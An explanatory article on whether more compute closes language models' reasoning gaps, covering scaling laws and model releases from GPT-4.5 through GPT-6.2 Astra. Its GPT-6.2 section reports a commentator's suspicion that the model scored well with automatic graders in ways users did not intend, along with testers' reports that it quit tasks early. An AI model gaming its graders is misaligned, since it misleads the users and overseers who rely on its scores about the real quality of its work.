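# Whether scaling language models closes their reasoning gaps

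## What scaling is, and what counts as a reasoning gap

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, the companies that build these models have generally used more computation ("compute") for each generation, because more compute has brought better predictions and, mostly, more useful models. This practice is called scaling. The most capable models at a given date, called frontier models, have still failed at certain kinds of reasoning that people can do. Researchers disagree about whether more compute will remove those failures, whether new methods will, or whether the failures will persist because of how language models work.

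People disagree partly because "scaling" can refer to three different ways of using compute, and "diminishing returns" to three different complaints. During the largest stage of training, developers track the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text and is at best an indirect sign of how well it reasons.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest training stage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a stretch of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After billions or trillions of such steps, the result is a base model. Any later training is called post-training.

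The loss is the score for this guessing, and lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, with invented numbers and one token per word, that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, then "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%. The negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91, and their average, 2.30, is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to that power, here 10, which means that over these three guesses the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "chocolate" 4% would have a loss of 2.07 and a perplexity of about 8. A loss of zero would mean that the model had been certain of every token and right.

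With logarithms to base 2, the same sum is measured in bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that it is then also the smallest number of bits that can store the text for a reader who has the same model. The three words above would take about ten bits. A good predictor is therefore a good compressor, and Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, relies heavily on this. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that the many other techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text. Many people would dispute that, but the arithmetic of the loss doesn't depend on it.

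Losses are hard to compare across companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), training regimens and datasets give different scores. A model with a loss of 1.8 may therefore be no better than another laboratory's model with a loss of 2.0.

### Three ways to spend more compute

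Scaling originally meant **larger pretraining runs**. The developer adds parameters, training text or both, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, puts that model's pretraining compute at ten times GPT-4's.

**More reinforcement learning** comes later, in post-training. In the version that matters most here, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, and the training procedure rewards the correct attempts. This is the main way to make a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers follow progress here by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, and its curve has a different shape from that of the loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025)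 fits an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the total gain has arrived, and B the steepness. Gains are slow at first, then fast, then slow again. A rival law makes the pass rate a linear function of the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the two and finds that both fit the data they were fitted to almost perfectly. When extrapolated to about twice the compute, both predict mathematics scores reliably but do less well on coding and planning. That range is too short for such curves to give a reliable ceiling for frontier models yet.

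**More inference compute per answer** leaves the model unchanged. Inference compute is what a model uses when it answers, and a developer or user can raise it by allowing a longer chain of thought, or by running many attempts and choosing among them. Training is a one-time cost, but every question adds to the cost of inference. *Pre-training isn't dead* therefore concludes that, at some volume of use, a larger model that needs fewer tokens to reach an answer becomes cheaper than a small one that needs many.

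Scores can also rise because of the harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and repeated turns during a task. A better harness is not scaling in any of these senses, though published results often combine the effects of both.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Confidence in larger pretraining runs rests on measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on anything from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss of each. As long as nothing else was the bottleneck, the loss followed three simple formulas, for the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C:

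L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

The constants N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls with scale. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, because 2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95.

The compute law assumes that the developer splits compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10 to the power of −0.05, or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2 to the power of 20 times the compute, or about a million times. A model that starts at a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase lowers the loss by a little less than the one before. The regularity of the trends impressed people in 2020. Some held over more than seven orders of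 magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of a bend at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

They also concluded from the fits that developers should use most of any additional compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, of up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training steps shrink. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have and so made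 data look less valuable. Many of the models in the earlier study were also very small.

To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters of an earlier model called Gopher, more than four times the text and about the same compute. It beat Gopher across a large range of tasks. Their formula for the loss has become the standard one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

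with fitted values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the last is the penalty for limited training data. Putting the two models into the formula shows where Gopher went wrong.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
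| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

E, the irreducible term, is the loss an ideal predictor would have, and it depends on the text and the tokenizer rather than the model. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the "entropy of natural text". People who begin a sentence with "I really like" continue it with many different words, and no amount of compute would let a model reliably predict which one a particular stranger chose. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 5.4, so on this fit even a perfect model would, on average, be as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

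If part of the loss is irreducible, a small fall in the total can be a large share of the possible improvement. The 2020 law has no irreducible term, so under it a million times the compute halves the loss. The 2022 law has an irreducible term of 1.69, so under it no model could halve Chinchilla's loss of 1.94. The remaining 0.25 covers everything a model could still learn from such text, including any reasoning that would help to predict it. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data, at a hundred times the compute, would remove half of that remainder but lower the total loss by only about 6%.

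The fitted values are somewhat suspect. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the formula from the published plots. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the printed coefficients, so the third decimals in the table are only illustrative. Margins of error as narrow as those stated would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the original team probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit still supported increasing model size and data together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, advises reading any such law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Neither law covers reinforcement learning or inference compute.

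### Diminishing returns in three senses

The claim that scaling has reached diminishing returns may mean that each unit of compute now reduces loss by less than it used to. This has always been true of pretraining, because loss follows a power law with a small exponent, as the 2020 paper reported. The more interesting question is whether loss has fallen more slowly or faster than the law predicts. That question reopened in November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its base models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from these figures that loss has fallen much more steeply since early 2026.

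A different complaint is that each unit of reduction in loss now brings less improvement on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. No law as tidy as the ones above connects loss to benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data on how benchmark performance follows pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear law, after suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could alter the trend completely. Scores sometimes level off while the loss goes on improving, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes from earlier work on both language and vision models. They can also jump after a long flat stretch, so the improvement in scores per unit of loss may grow as well as shrink.

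In the remaining sense, each benchmark point may have less practical value to the people who use the model. The usual example is GPT-4.5. *Pre-training isn't dead* found that GPT-4.5's scores were on or above the trend for its pretraining compute, but still called the release a letdown. Later points can also be worth more. If a program fills in tax forms correctly 90% of the time, somebody has to check every form. At 99.9%, they might stop checking, which would make the last few points worth more than all the earlier ones.

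These claims are independent. A customer can be right that a new model is no more useful even when the loss curve is smooth, and a disappointing product launch is poor evidence that pretraining has stopped working.

### What counts as a reasoning gap

A reasoning gap is a kind of reasoning problem that people solve but models fail, or that models fail once someone rewords or lengthens it. The failure has to recur across a recognizable class of problems, since people also make occasional mistakes. A failure caused by a missing fact is a gap in knowledge, not reasoning. Researchers look for reasoning gaps with three kinds of test.

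The simplest way to find a reasoning gap is to give models problems that people find easy. This has the advantage of needing no theory of reasoning. The result depends on who the people are, how long they have and whether they can use pencil and paper, so a fair comparison has to fix these conditions. If most adults can keep track of objects as someone moves them between boxes, and a model cannot, the model has a reasoning gap, whatever else it can do.

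Rewording a problem tests whether a model can solve it or has only memorized the answer. The tester keeps the logic but changes the names, the numbers or the order of the sentences, and perhaps adds an irrelevant remark. A student who can work out when two trains will meet can do the same for two cyclists. A model may have seen the train problem in its training data, which is called contamination, and then its correct answer shows little about its reasoning. If the reworded problems are no harder than the originals, a lower score on them suggests how much of the original score came from memory.

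The lengthening test keeps the rule the same and increases the number of steps. The tester might ask for the order of five people in a queue, given a list of clues, and then for the order of twenty-five. Scores can fall simply because longer problems give more chances to make a mistake. A solver who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish ten steps without error about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time, using the same method. People doing long sums by hand are also more likely to slip as the sums get longer. A falling score suggests a gap if it drops much more steeply than a steady error rate would produce, or if the solver fails at lengths that people handle easily.

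Whether a gap has closed also depends on how much computation and which tools the model can use. A base model may fail a problem that a reasoning model solves after generating several thousand tokens of reasoning, and a harness with a calculator may fix an arithmetic failure without changing the model. A claim that scaling closed a gap is therefore incomplete without the kind of scaling used.

### Why a lower loss does not settle it

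The loss is an average over every token, and only a few of them depend on reasoning. A worked solution might have a thousand tokens, of which only one, the answer, depends on getting the reasoning right. If a model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%, the gap on this problem has closed for most purposes, and the loss on the passage falls by 0.0045. If the model instead raises the probability of each of the other 999 tokens (the spelling, punctuation and stock phrases) by a factor of 1.01, the loss falls by 0.0099, more than twice as much, but the probability of the correct answer is still 1%.

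In experiments on small models, pretraining loss was also an imperfect guide to reasoning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models that differed in one pretraining setting and were then trained further on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reason better afterwards. But some models with similar losses differed in how well they reasoned, and in several groups a model with a lower loss did worse than one with a higher loss.

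Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same, because the loss doesn't reflect gains made outside pretraining. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to a summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general index of capability. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits from results on many benchmarks. With the base model's loss held constant, the score rose by about 6.9 points a year, roughly half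 the pace of the best such models overall. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure carries over to the closed models of the leading companies.

Pretraining loss is still a useful guide. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that as a model's loss fell on the kind of text it was trained on, it fell nearly in step on other kinds. Raschka notes that log-perplexity is still a good indicator of perceived performance in real use. Pretraining also affects what later stages can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on records of human games and tested them on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining kept their lead after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, which gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. A fall in pretraining loss is therefore a fair reason to expect better reasoning after post-training, but only tests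 on the reworded and lengthened problems can show whether a particular gap has closed.

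## Model releases and the expectations they met or missed, 2024 to 2026

Most people judged scaling by its products. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could perform many tasks without retraining, and competitors needed about a year to catch up with GPT-4, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (August 2025). OpenAI had used roughly a hundred times more training compute for each whole-number generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Users came to expect each new generation to be much more capable than the last. From late 2024 several releases disappointed them, though the companies had scaled different things in different releases, and in one case had scaled pretraining down.

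### Orion and GPT-4.5

In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a model then in training, code-named Orion, would likely be significantly better than the company's last flagship. The Information, a technology news site, reported both his prediction and the result in a November 2024 article, excerpted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Orion beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, which summarizes the same article, Orion was better with language but did not consistently beat its predecessor at programming.

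That month, Bloomberg also reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's own expectations, above all in coding, according to MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024). In NDTV's copy of the story, three people said that Google's next Gemini model was not living up to internal expectations, and Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. Two people blamed Orion's coding results partly on a shortage of code to train on. New sources of high-quality human-written text were also getting harder to find.

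These reports concern pretraining and rely on unnamed insiders who gave no scores. If the explanation about data is right, the result is roughly what the 2022 scaling law predicts. Enlarging a model without finding more suitable text reduces the error the law attributes to model size, but not the error it attributes to limited data. Orion would then be evidence of a data shortage, which a company might or might not be able to fix, rather than evidence against the law.

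OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the model was Orion, that OpenAI had intended it to be GPT-5, and that it never showed the across-the-board improvement the name would have implied. Understanding AI describes Altman's introduction as "half-hearted" and quotes him calling the model a "giant, expensive model" that "won't crush benchmarks". One critic of generative AI called the model "a nothing burger". In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster".

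GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a release in which the developer scaled pretraining and little else. By the estimate given earlier, it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. A full generation had meant a hundredfold increase, so this was half a generation on a logarithmic scale, and 4.5 was a fair number for it. Its benchmark scores at least kept up with the trend for its pretraining compute, so it is hard to argue that pretraining had stopped working.

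The competition had changed. In September 2024 OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, which gained a great deal from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer on each question. GPT-4.5 had neither advantage, and customers compared it with models that had them. It also cost more to run than many of those models.

### Behemoth and Grok 4

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 as the most powerful model in its Llama 4 family, while still training it, and released only the smaller models at that time. Epoch AI notes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform the best models from rival labs.

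Elon Musk's company xAI got further with Grok 4, but not as far as its spending might suggest. According to the magazine Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". Lohn and others suspect that rivals had better training methods.

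Both cases compare companies that differ in data, methods and staff as well as compute. They are good evidence that a larger run doesn't guarantee a company first place. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the company with the best methods made its own run ten times larger, which is the kind of change the scaling laws describe.

### The launch of GPT-5

Many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. It was released on August 7, 2025, after Altman had done a lot to raise expectations. Shortly before the launch, he posted a still from a Star Wars film showing the Death Star. At the launch event, he likened GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4o (a 2024 model) to a college student, and GPT-5 to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". His description of GPT-5 in February as "a system that integrates a lot of our technology, including o3" was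 more sober and turned out to be more accurate.

OpenAI shipped a system of that kind, GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as several models and a router, a program that sends each request to either a quick model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI made this the only option in ChatGPT without warning. The router broke almost at once, and the company soon gave paying customers their older models back. Misleading charts in the presentation and tight usage limits made things worse. Within days, more than 4,000 people had signed a petition for the return of GPT-4o, according to Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*. Newport himself wrote that GPT-5 "seemed to be just fine".

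GPT-5's scores were good but not startling. It scored 74.9% on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, compared with 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, it scored 94.6%, compared with 88.9% for o3. It ranked first on an index of ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but scored below Grok 4 on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

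On Polymarket, a betting site, the implied chance that OpenAI would have the best AI model at the end of August fell from 75% to 14% within an hour. The bet was about OpenAI's rank among its competitors, although people often cite the drop as evidence about progress. The price would have fallen just as far if GPT-5 had been a large improvement but traders had thought Google's best model was still slightly better.

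The best-known review of GPT-5 came from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s. In *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, he granted that it was "not a terrible model" and that it got several early test questions right. But he complained that it was "barely better than last month's flavor of the month", meaning Grok 4, and that it still made familiar kinds of error. Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus consults on chess, confirmed that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of the game. It also did badly when Marcus tried it on images. Marcus argued that these results refuted the idea that scaling alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with a person's general abilities.

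The surviving errors are the stronger part of this review. The rules of chess are the same in famous and obscure games, so a model that breaks one has failed at something a careful beginner can do. But Marcus did not run a controlled test, and the router makes launch-week examples hard to interpret, because someone who posted a blunder may have been using the quick model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, complains that people were evaluating the default version instead of GPT-5-Thinking, the reasoning version. A collection of blunders also cannot give an error rate, since nobody counts the questions that the model answered correctly.

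### The case for GPT-5

Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI botched and overhyped the release of GPT-5, but argues that the size of the improvement depends on which earlier model one compares it with. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, each of which delivered part of the improvement. Someone who had used o3 for months saw a modest step, while someone who went straight from the GPT-4 of March 2023 to GPT-5 would have seen a very large one. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought that the year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 in April 2025 brought a bigger jump in performance and usefulness than the whole of GPT-3 to GPT-4.

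Epoch AI compared the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, using benchmarks that people cared about in each period, and found dramatic improvements both times. It had to use different benchmarks for each comparison because by 2025 models had nearly perfect scores on most of the tests that GPT-3 could do at all.

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has estimated models' time horizons across the whole period. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, or about 5.2 doublings in some 33 months. GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's, or about 4.6 doublings in 29 months. The horizon doubled about every six months in both intervals, so growth did not slow.

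The benchmark part of the comparison is weaker. Epoch AI deliberately chose tests on which the earlier model of each pair had struggled, which left plenty of room for improvement in both periods. It also compared raw percentage points, although going from 90% to 95% may be harder than going from 50% to 55%. For three of the tests, it had no scores for the original GPT-4 and used later versions, so those gains are, if anything, understated. Epoch AI calls its approach naive and its choice of tests subjective.

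This defense answers the charge that AI had stopped improving, but it doesn't support the older idea that bigger pretraining runs drive improvement, since o1 and o3 got their gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Newport argues that companies turned to post-training because larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains, and that post-training improved performance on particular kinds of task rather than producing the broad leaps of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Understanding AI suggested that reasoning models might also be reaching diminishing returns, because there had been no big jump in the six months before GPT-5, though it added that this was hard to know. The releases of the following year, described below, make that suggestion look premature.

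### Why OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute

Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 was probably the first numbered GPT to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, in this case GPT-4.5. Many of GPT-5's critics had assumed that OpenAI built a much larger model and got little for it. Epoch's conclusion is an estimate, since OpenAI had not published the figures, and it covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development was rising, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments.

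Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. With the new reinforcement learning methods, tripling post-training compute could improve a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold and still match the old performance. In its illustrative example, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million and $2 million, reducing the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

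Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself would have given OpenAI the benefit of both, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI held back mostly for lack of time. Reinforcement learning on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to attempt every task and the developer needs many trial runs to get the training right. It also requires a large supply of suitable tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic was ahead in coding, customers had been waiting almost two years for GPT-5, and OpenAI could finish a smaller model by August.

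OpenAI was also short of chips. Transformer calculates with Josh You that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 arithmetic operations of pretraining to continue the old pattern of a hundredfold increase. Josh You estimates that such a run would have occupied at least 200,000 GPUs, the processors used for training, and probably many more. OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025 and needed a large share of them to answer users' questions. Altman later gave a similar account, reproduced by Mowshowitz, in which OpenAI could have made "another giant model" but would have had to disappoint many of the people who wanted to use it, so it chose to "optimize for inference cost".

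Epoch AI did not expect this to last. On one estimate, developers could multiply the compute for this kind of post-training by ten every four months. If it started at a hundredth of the pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the compute for the whole training run by more than five, so scaling post-training would no longer take little compute. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but said that a lack of good pretraining data or of tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

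### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made a series of smaller releases, from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to 9to5Mac. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Axios (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model a "generational leap" and closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era".

The forecast held up. OpenAI said that Astra came from its largest training run, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. That would make the run larger than GPT-4.5's. The size of the increase is uncertain because OpenAI gave the number of chips but not the number of operations, which also depends on how fast the chips were and how long they ran. For the same reason, it is unclear whether Astra contradicts a narrower forecast by You, who had expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 operations before 2027.

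Aidan Clark, a researcher at OpenAI, made the most specific claim about what the extra scale had achieved. He said the step from Sol to Astra was larger than the step from earlier models to Sol, judging by tests the company runs during pretraining (Franzen 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Franzen also reports that OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI likewise cites "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

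Users were enthusiastic about Astra. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access and put more than 20 billion tokens through the model, described it as one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". But the best-known independent index, from Artificial Analysis, showed no progress on launch day, giving Astra the same 61 points as GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted the same day that this was 5 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The result raised doubts about the index in South Korea, where the government had used it to choose which domestic AI projects to support. 서 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, reported that Astra shared fifth place among 202 models while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was declaring that AGI had arrived.

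Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) published new results in which Astra scored 53, tied with Fable 5.1 for first place and 6 points above Sol. Astra and Sol both scored lower than before, and a gap opened between them, because the index had changed. Epoch AI's own index also put Astra first, with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164 and Sol's 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The individual scores that OpenAI published at launch help explain how Astra and Sol could look both identical and a generation apart.

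| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (biology) | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Artificial Analysis index, launch day | 60.9 | 61.2 |
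| Artificial Analysis index, September 9 | 47 | 53 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 |

Astra's improvement was real but uneven, so "generational leap" describes only part of it. Neither model had much left to gain on GPQA Diamond. The business and scientific tasks left more room, and Astra's score on them more than doubled. An index averages its tests, so its result depends on how many of each kind it includes. Some of the flat results were not due to a ceiling. Astra barely improved on the biology test at 60%, and it did slightly worse than Sol on an Artificial Analysis benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, where it also took about half as many turns per task.

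### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, 2026, reversed the earlier split between index scores and users' judgments. It scored 62 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, second only to Claude Fable 5.2 with 65, and cost an average of $4 per task, compared with $26.54 for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures come from 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report whose title contrasts soaring scores with failure in actual use. Artificial Analysis has listed the September model at 57. If both scores come from the same version of the index, the gain was 5 points in eleven weeks.

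Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, promoted it as a model that "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" for $20 a month. Eight minutes after the release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Theo Browne, a developer with a large following, published a long post about why he hated it. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it unstable and odd, and considered it OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without a clear improvement.

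*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers said the model got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One tester let it work on a program for days, and the program ended up performing worse than before. The same group praised the model for finding problems that other models had missed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the reaction as very high intelligence with very low wisdom. The model could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and Mowshowitz suspects that it was good at scoring well with automatic graders in ways that users did not intend.

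Some of this may concern a version the public never used. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. But the late changes probably don't account for all of it, since Altman also conceded that there was "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with", and Mowshowitz still found the feedback mostly negative ten days after the release.

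OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 chiefly as a cheaper and more efficient model, at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task, so its release is hard to use as evidence for either side of the scaling debate. Its critics said it applied its reasoning ability to the wrong thing or stopped before it had finished, not that it had reached the limit of that ability. These faults could come from the choice of tasks and rewards in reinforcement learning as easily as from a limit of scaling.

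### Launches as evidence about scaling

A disappointing launch is evidence against a kind of scaling only if the developer did more of that scaling and the result fell short of predictions based on earlier models. GPT-5 is therefore almost no evidence about larger pretraining runs, since OpenAI appears to have made a smaller one. It does show that in 2025 OpenAI judged extra compute to be more useful in post-training than in pretraining, given the chips and time it had. That judgment reflected its constraints at the time, and a year later, with more chips, the company returned to larger pretraining runs.

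GPT-4.5 is the strongest evidence for diminishing returns, because OpenAI did scale pretraining and was itself disappointed. Altman's optimism in May 2024 matters more here than the reviews in February 2025. The people with the best data on the model had expected more, so something in their reasoning was wrong. Perhaps the loss fell less than the scaling law predicted, which would be a failure of the law. Or perhaps the loss fell as predicted but improved the model less than they had expected, especially in coding, which would only confirm that the law doesn't predict usefulness. Reviewers could not tell which had happened, because they do not measure loss.

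Launches are even less informative about particular reasoning gaps. Marcus's chess examples are fair evidence that one gap was still open in at least one configuration of GPT-5. To find out whether scale was closing it, someone would have to give the same chess problems to a series of models, with the reasoning setting fixed and the compute known. Launch-week reviewers rarely do this, and they tend to pick new problems once a model solves the old ones, such as counting the letter "r" in "blueberries", which Marcus found OpenAI had already fixed.

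The same caution applies to successes. Astra was OpenAI's largest run and did better than Sol on most tests, as believers in pretraining would have predicted. But OpenAI had also invested heavily in reinforcement learning, and its best result on ARC-AGI depended partly on a different harness. Every score in the table is also consistent with the view that post-training produced most of the improvement.

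## The case that more scale closes the gaps

The people who most expect scale to close the remaining reasoning gaps base their case on loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. They think the reasoning failures will go away as loss falls. This is mainly a claim about pretraining, though some of its best-known supporters also count reinforcement learning and inference compute as forms of scaling.

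### Who holds this view

Proponents of scaling most often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay about AI research in general. Sutton argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Many chess researchers had spent years trying to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Each time, the built-in knowledge helped at first and later held the field back.

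The essay never mentions language models. Sutton expects two methods, learning and search, to keep improving with compute. Learning would cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while search is closer to inference compute. The essay is therefore a good argument against hand-built reasoning modules, but a weaker one for next-token prediction. One line even seems to count against language models. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a model pretrained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered.

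A year later, Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, applied the idea to language models. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word, yet it could do some arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples. Branwen took this as a sign that neural networks generalize better as they absorb more data and compute, "manifesting new abilities" at a scale that was still trivial by global standards. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 but made moderate gains on benchmarks, and Branwen recalled two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, that the consensus at the time was "disappointing". By then Branwen thought the hypothesis had held up.

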